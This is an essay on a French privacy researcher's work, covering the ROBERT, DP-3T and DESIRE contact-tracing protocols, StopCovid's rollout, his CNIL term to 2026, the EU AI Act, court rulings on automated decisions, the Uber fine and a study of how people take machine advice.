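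A comic-style guide, Inria's *Protocole ROBERT* (2020), follows three users called Alice, Bernard and Charles. With the technical details that Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) give in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, the protocol works like this:

1. Alice installs the app. A central server gives it a permanent number, without learning her name, and a batch of temporary identifiers.
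2. Her phone broadcasts these over Bluetooth, one after another. Bernard's and Charles's phones store the ones they receive, and hers stores theirs. Nobody records a location.
3. Alice tests positive and receives a code. If she agrees, her phone uses it to upload the identifiers it has received while she may have been contagious, but not her own.
4. The server holds the keys to the identifiers, so it can work out which permanent number each one belongs to. It then calculates a risk score for each of those users.
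5. Every phone asks the server several times a day whether its user is at risk. Bernard and Charles receive an alert, without being told whom they caught up with or when.

In a decentralised system, the phones do most of this themselves. European researchers had proposed one, DP-3T, shortly before ROBERT, and Apple and Google built a very similar design into their operating systems. Each phone creates its own secret keys and derives its identifiers from them. If Alice tests positive, her phone uploads its keys, and the server publishes them. The other phones download the list, check it against the identifiers they have stored and calculate the risk.

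ROBERT and DP-3T protect users against different attackers. A dishonest operator of ROBERT's server could try to re-identify users and find out whom infected people had met. Under DP-3T the operator learns much less, but the identifiers of infected people become public, so a neighbour who has recorded Bluetooth signals along with the time and place can try to work out who was infected. The Académie des sciences (2020) made the same comparison in May.

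### The dispute over the central server

The summary of *ROBERT* assumes an "honest-but-curious" authority, which follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. The team worried more about malicious users. In *DESIRE* (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020), they also argued for a central server on public health grounds. It lets health officials see how many people have been exposed, adjust the risk score as they learn about the virus and avoid sending more alerts than the testing centres can handle.

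Their critics trusted the authority less. In *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design* (2020), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, with Weine and Lipp, objected that an attacker who compromised the one server could expose everyone. Other French researchers, some of them at Inria, doubted that any design could provide the promised privacy. In "Le traçage anonyme, dangereux oxymore" ("Anonymous tracing, a dangerous oxymoron"), they described an employer who switches on a spare phone only during a job interview. If that phone later receives an alert, the employer knows that the candidate is infected. A year later, in *Risques et limites des applications de traçage covid-19* (2021), one of these researchers, Cortier, responded "Really?!" to a promise by the head of Inria that nobody, not even the state, could obtain a list of infected people or of their social contacts.

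The ROBERT team had published its own comparison, "Proximity Tracing Approaches: Comparative Impact Analysis", which weighed alternatives as the facial recognition method did. The team ranked the identification of infected people among the most serious risks and argued that a central server reduced it. But it acknowledged that an attacker could register a new account for each person they wanted to check, so the protection depended on how hard accounts were to obtain. Castelluccia and colleagues later accepted that the spare-phone trick works against every such system and proposed ways to limit it, such as requiring more than one risky contact before an alert or adding some randomness to the replies.

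Much of this disagreement was about whom to fear, which cryptography cannot settle. In a note to their facial recognition method, Castelluccia and Le Métayer had themselves written that opponents of surveillance cameras often assume that the operator cannot be trusted, and that people should discuss this assumption openly. ROBERT's designers chose whom to fear before the public could discuss it. They called the argument over centralisation "misleading", although it was largely about that choice.

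The claim that ROBERT was more robust against malicious users did not hold up well when researchers checked it. Morio and colleagues modelled ROBERT, DP-3T and Germany's app, which used the Apple and Google design, in software that searches systematically for attacks. They found 27 patterns of attack across the three and concluded that ROBERT was more vulnerable to mass false alerts. The difference comes from what an infected person's phone uploads. Under ROBERT, an attacker who controls such a phone can add identifiers that accomplices have collected elsewhere, for instance outside a parliament, and the server will treat their owners as contacts. In the decentralised designs the phone uploads only its own keys, so the attacker must have broadcast that phone's identifiers near the victims beforehand. Morio and colleagues examined false alerts, so their result does not show which design protects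 privacy better.

### What StopCovid did in practice

The CNIL accepted the app in principle in April 2020, provided that it was voluntary and useful, and gave a largely favourable opinion on the finished version in May. Kobeissi complained that the developers presented the May opinion as a much broader endorsement than it was. StopCovid launched on 2 June.

Within two weeks Gaëtan Leurent, who co-wrote the "oxymoron" paper, discovered that the app uploaded all of an infected user's contacts. The government had told people that only contacts within a metre for at least 15 minutes would count. It replied that phones change identifiers every 15 minutes, so only the server could tell that a contact of 12 minutes and one of five minutes involved the same person. The design did create this problem, but that did not excuse the gap between what the app did and what the public had been told. In July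 the CNIL gave the health ministry formal notice to correct several breaches of data protection law. By then a new version filtered contacts on the phone, but people who had not updated were still sending everything. The ministry complied, and the CNIL closed the case in September.

StopCovid sent few alerts in its first months. After three weeks it had 1.9 million downloads and had sent 14 alerts. By mid-August it had sent 72. Cases were low that summer, so these figures do not prove that such an app could never work. Epidemiologists had argued in April that the app could trace contacts instantly, which manual tracing could not, in an article reproduced in a press kit from DREETS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, a regional state office. Their claim was testable by the standards of the facial recognition method, and StopCovid's first summer did not support it. In October France replaced the app with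 TousAntiCovid, which still used ROBERT. The two apps together reached more than 12.3 million downloads, according to Morio and colleagues.

*DESIRE* (Boutet, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the successor protocol, partly blames Apple and Google, which restrict how apps can use Bluetooth and did not lift the restrictions for countries that wanted their own design. The complaint is fair, because a government that trusted its own health authority still needed permission from two American companies to act on that judgement.

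### DESIRE

DESIRE uses a secret token for each encounter instead of identifiers that a server can trace. Alice's phone picks a secret number X and broadcasts gˣ, where g is a number that every phone knows. Bernard's phone picks Y and broadcasts gʸ. Each phone raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gˣʸ. It is practically impossible to recover X from gˣ, so an eavesdropper who hears both broadcasts cannot work out gˣʸ.

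For example, suppose g is only 5 and the phones keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If X is 6 and Y is 15, the phones broadcast 8 and 19, and both end up with 2. Real phones use numbers far too large for anyone to try every possibility.

Each phone then puts the shared number through a hash function H, which scrambles it irreversibly, to make two tokens:

T₁ = H("1", gˣʸ) and T₂ = H("2", gˣʸ)

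Alice's phone uses T₁ to query the server about her risk and keeps T₂ to upload if she tests positive. Bernard's phone does the reverse. If Alice tests positive, the server finds a match when Bernard's phone queries it with T₂. The server cannot connect her upload with her earlier queries, because those used T₁. The server also receives her tokens separately and in random order, so it cannot reassemble the list of people she met.

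| | ROBERT | DP-3T, Apple and Google | DESIRE, central version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the identifiers | Server | Phones | Phones |
| What an infected user uploads | Identifiers received from others | Own keys | A token for each encounter |
| Who calculates the risk | Server | Phones | Server |
| Main weakness | The operator can learn about users' contacts | Outsiders can try to recognise infected people | The operator can track some users with its own Bluetooth transmitters |

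This answers much of the criticism. It also makes mass false alerts much harder, because an attacker can no longer upload an identifier that somebody overheard. The victim's phone must have taken part in the exchange, so the only remaining attacks are those that relay signals between distant phones within a single period of about 15 minutes. The protection against the operator is less complete. The server encrypts each user's record with a key that it then deletes, leaving the only copy on the phone. Someone who stole the database would therefore get little from it, but the phone sends the key with every request, and a dishonest operator could keep the key.

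Boutet and colleagues built a working prototype and showed that countries could use the same tokens with a central risk score, a server that stores nothing about users, or a fully decentralised system. Their claim that even the decentralised version avoids any risk of stigma for infected people goes too far. The published tokens mean nothing to strangers, but a user with a modified app could see which of their own encounters matched, and may well remember who the other person was.

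France never adopted DESIRE, which was still experimental when a member of the team reviewed its work in *TousAntiCovid (TAC), ROBERT, DÉSIRÉ et CLÉA* (Roca, 2021). In June 2021, TousAntiCovid added another protocol, CLÉA, to warn people who had scanned a QR code at a place where infections were later found. Roca describes CLÉA as decentralised, because users do not share health data.

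## On the French data protection authority while Europe legislated, 2021 to 2026

Castelluccia joined the college of the CNIL in 2021, a few months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and left in August 2026, two years after the Act became law. He had no formal part in writing the Act, but the CNIL will have to enforce much of it in France.

### A seat on the college

Castelluccia was one of five members whose five-year terms ended in the summer of 2026. Their successors started on 2 August, according to MLex's *French data regulator appoints five new board members* (2026). His seat appears to have gone to Benjamin Nguyen, another academic computer scientist. Castelluccia's term very probably began on 1 August 2021, since a colleague who left at the same time gives that date for the start of his own term in a CV, LIPHA's *Bertrand du Marais*.

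He held one of five seats for people with relevant expertise. The government fills three of these, and the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate fill one each, according to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025). In April 2025 the five included two computing specialists, one from Inria and one from the research organisation CNRS. In *Amendement N° 386* (2025), Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who also sat on the college, defended such seats against a proposed change to the college. He argued that researchers were essential to its independence.

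Each member follows certain subjects. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2021* lists Castelluccia's as digital administration, electronic communications and new technologies, research and statistics. By the time of the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), he was the member for artificial intelligence. The full college meets once a week, hears a report on each draft decision and discusses it. It spends much of its time on bills and decrees on which the government wants, or must seek, the CNIL's opinion. It also examines guidelines and recommendations. A separate panel of six members imposes the fines, and neither annual report lists Castelluccia among them. So although he had spent years studying Google's ads, he would have had no vote on the €325 million fine against Google in September 2025 over cookies and Gmail ads.

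The college decides collectively, so its positions are not evidence of his own views. Its main work on AI in this period concerned the GDPR. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities jointly advised that the GDPR applies to many AI models trained on personal data, because the models can memorise that data. In 2025 the CNIL completed a set of 13 practical guides for developers. One covers when developers may train a model without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". To rely on this ground, their interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate.

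A developer also has to check whether a finished model contains personal data. In June 2025, the CNIL launched PANAME with Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and a government centre for digital regulation. The project is building software to test models for personal data. Castelluccia had worked on the same problem in hospital data, though that does not make PANAME his project. On 20 July 2026, shortly before he left, the CNIL and a government advisory council published a note on AI agents and the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026) records the note's publication.

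Castelluccia also continued to publish research. *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with 19 others, proposed governing the collection and use of brain data through binding law, ethical guidelines, responsible innovation and human rights.

### The 2019 proposals and the law

The AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their use. Article 5 bans a few practices. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system, and some on the deployer, who uses it.

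The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone them. They would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm DWF (2026) still described this as a proposal in an April 2026 newsletter. The latest text of the Act will give the current start date.

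The Act resembles the 2019 study in several places, but that doesn't prove the study influenced it. Impact assessments and certification were familiar ideas by then, and even the study's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) was borrowed.

The nearest equivalent to the AIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. It binds public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, is exempt. The Act therefore covers far fewer private companies than Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted:

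| Use of a system | AIA required under the 2019 proposal | Assessment required under Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare office ranks benefit claims | Yes | Yes |
| A bank scores loan applicants | Yes | Yes |
| A private employer filters job applications | Yes | No |
| A transport platform suspends drivers | Yes | No |
| Someone plays chess against a computer | No | No |

The last two private uses that Article 27 does not cover, hiring and suspending workers, are high-risk under Annex III. Their operators will usually still need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but the 2019 study had criticised DPIAs for lacking outside scrutiny. Article 27 only partly corrects this, by requiring deployers to notify the market surveillance authority, the regulator responsible for the system, of their assessment's results. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, though police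 and migration authorities use a section closed to the public.

The assessment required by Article 27 also covers less than the AIA. A deployer must describe how it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer does not have to justify the purpose, which was the first question in the AIA, or consider the risks of not using the system.

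The 2019 study also left open who decides that a system has no significant effect. Under Article 6 the provider decides, and it can declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot do this if the system profiles people. It must document its reasons and register the system, which makes a false claim easier to discover. The Commission's omnibus proposal would have removed the registration requirement.

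The Act relies less on independent certification than the study did. Under Article 43, diagnostic software that already needs an outside certifier as a medical device still needs one. For nearly everything in Annex III, including systems that help judges, the provider checks its own compliance. Biometric systems need an outside body only if the provider has not fully followed official technical standards. European courts could therefore use a tool like COMPAS, which would probably count as high-risk rather than banned, without any independent test.

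The Act's rules on oversight come closer to what the 2019 study proposed. Regulators can demand a system's documentation and training data, and Article 74 lets them see the source code if testing has not been enough, which is the disclosure to auditors that the study recommended. Like the study, the Act divides the work among several authorities. The French government's plan, which Parliament was still examining in the spring of 2026, gives the CNIL a large part of it, including biometrics, employment, migration and policing. The CNIL would also check for banned practices and warn of threats to fundamental rights. Its AI department had six people, and the power to examine source code will achieve little unless staff have time to use it.

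The Digital Services Act partly meets the study's call to give researchers access to company data. Article 40 lets approved researchers studying risks to society request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It also requires those companies to let qualified researchers collect public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service forbade such collection. Article 40 addresses the loophole the study had found in terms of use, but only for the largest platforms, so it does not help a researcher who wants to test an insurer or a recruitment tool.

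Article 5 bans the police from using facial recognition to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except to find victims and missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, and the police must first carry out the assessment in Article 27. Searching recorded footage is high-risk but lawful. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, which leaves room for the public debate that Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted to come first. The ban does not cover private companies, so a shop that scans its customers' faces has to satisfy the GDPR instead.

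Lawmakers also tried to define manipulation, which Castelluccia's essay on the subject had not done. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if it impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Because the harm must be significant, the ban does not cover most advertising. A separate regulation, which has applied since October 2025, sets stricter rules for political advertising. According to the CNIL, political advertisers may target people online only with data collected from those people with their consent, and may not use sensitive data to profile them.

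### A right to an explanation

The EU Court of Justice has largely settled whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and whether a token human check is enough to avoid it. Both questions were open in 2019.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. A human signature is therefore no longer enough to avoid Article 22, but a court still has to establish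 how heavily the person who signed relied on the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much she can see.

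The ruling settles that the right exists, and its approach to trade secrets is close to that of the 2019 study. It does not solve the technical problem of producing a faithful explanation. A complex model's refusal of an applicant may have several causes, and any of a dozen changes to her data might have reversed the result, so the company can choose which of these to mention.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills another gap by giving people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most high-risk uses in Annex III and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used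 a ranking system could rely on this right without proving how far the recruiter followed the ranking.

### The Uber fine

Article 22 has also led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. Uber's main European base is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority led the case and the CNIL assisted, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

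The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it fined the company another €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had, without any human involvement, suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. It also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers how these decisions worked, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) describes the fine as the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

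Uber is appealing. It denies that it ever automated permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate, pointing out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. Even a short suspension can matter to a driver who earns nothing while it lasts.

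The case supports the 2019 study's argument for accountability over explanations alone. A single driver could hardly have shown that no human was involved, but a regulator could demand the evidence. The case also took six years. A newer EU directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses the problem more directly by requiring, in Article 10, that a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

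### What a human check is worth

The legal question was easy for the Dutch authority once it had found that no human was involved at all. A platform can comply by employing someone to approve the software's recommendations, and the value of the check then depends on how that person responds to them. Castelluccia had studied this with Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi, two researchers in Germany. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), they asked whether people take advice more readily from a machine that makes the same kinds of mistakes as they do.

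They used three tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting from a summary of a speed date whether a participant wanted to see the other person again, and predicting from a defendant's profile whether he or she would reoffend within two years. The defendants' profiles came from ProPublica's data on COMPAS. In a first survey, 305 people answered 50 questions on one of the tasks without help, and the researchers learned which questions people found hard.

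The researchers then built artificial advisers by starting from the correct answers and changing some of them. One adviser made its mistakes on the questions that most people got wrong, another on those that most people got right, and a third at random. The researchers compared two sets of these three advisers, with equal accuracy within each set. In one set, the advisers were as accurate as a majority vote among the people surveyed, which was 60% for reoffending. In the other, they were right 84% of the time.

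Another 596 people used these advisers. For each question they gave an answer, saw the machine's advice and then gave a final answer. In the first 25 questions they found out each time whether they and the machine had been right, so they could learn its weaknesses. In the next 25 they got no feedback, but gained or lost 10 cents per answer.

| | Mistakes like people's | Random mistakes | Mistakes unlike people's |
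|---|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Person then switched to the advice | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Such switches as a share of all answers | 11% | 14% | 15% |

People were much more willing to defer to the machine whose mistakes resembled their own. They also rated it as more useful, predictable and accurate, although the two machines were equally accurate. People still changed more answers in total with the other machine, because it disagreed with them more than twice as often.

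A reviewer is supposed to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that similarity helps people do this, but their regression estimates point to a difference. When the familiar machine contradicted people, they switched about 47% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. For the unfamiliar machine, the figures were about 36% and 12%. People were better at telling the unfamiliar machine's good advice from its bad, probably because it made its mistakes on easy questions, where they trusted their own judgement, but they still rejected its correct advice nearly two-thirds of the time. It improved their accuracy slightly more than the familiar machine did, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

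This is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, remain aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, and override them when necessary. But a reviewer is less likely to catch mistakes she would have made herself, and a system trained on past human decisions may well repeat those mistakes. Making the system's mistakes less human would help her catch them, but she would also ignore more of its good advice.

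The participants were American volunteers, younger and better educated than the general population, with a few cents at stake. Judges and fraud investigators may behave differently. They may also see the machine's recommendation before they have formed an opinion. Everyone in the experiment had to answer first, which could have made them more independent than a real reviewer. An organisation could test its own staff by giving them cases with known answers and planting errors in the advice. Article 27 requires the deployer to describe its arrangements for human oversight, but not to run such a test or otherwise show that the arrangements catch mistakes.
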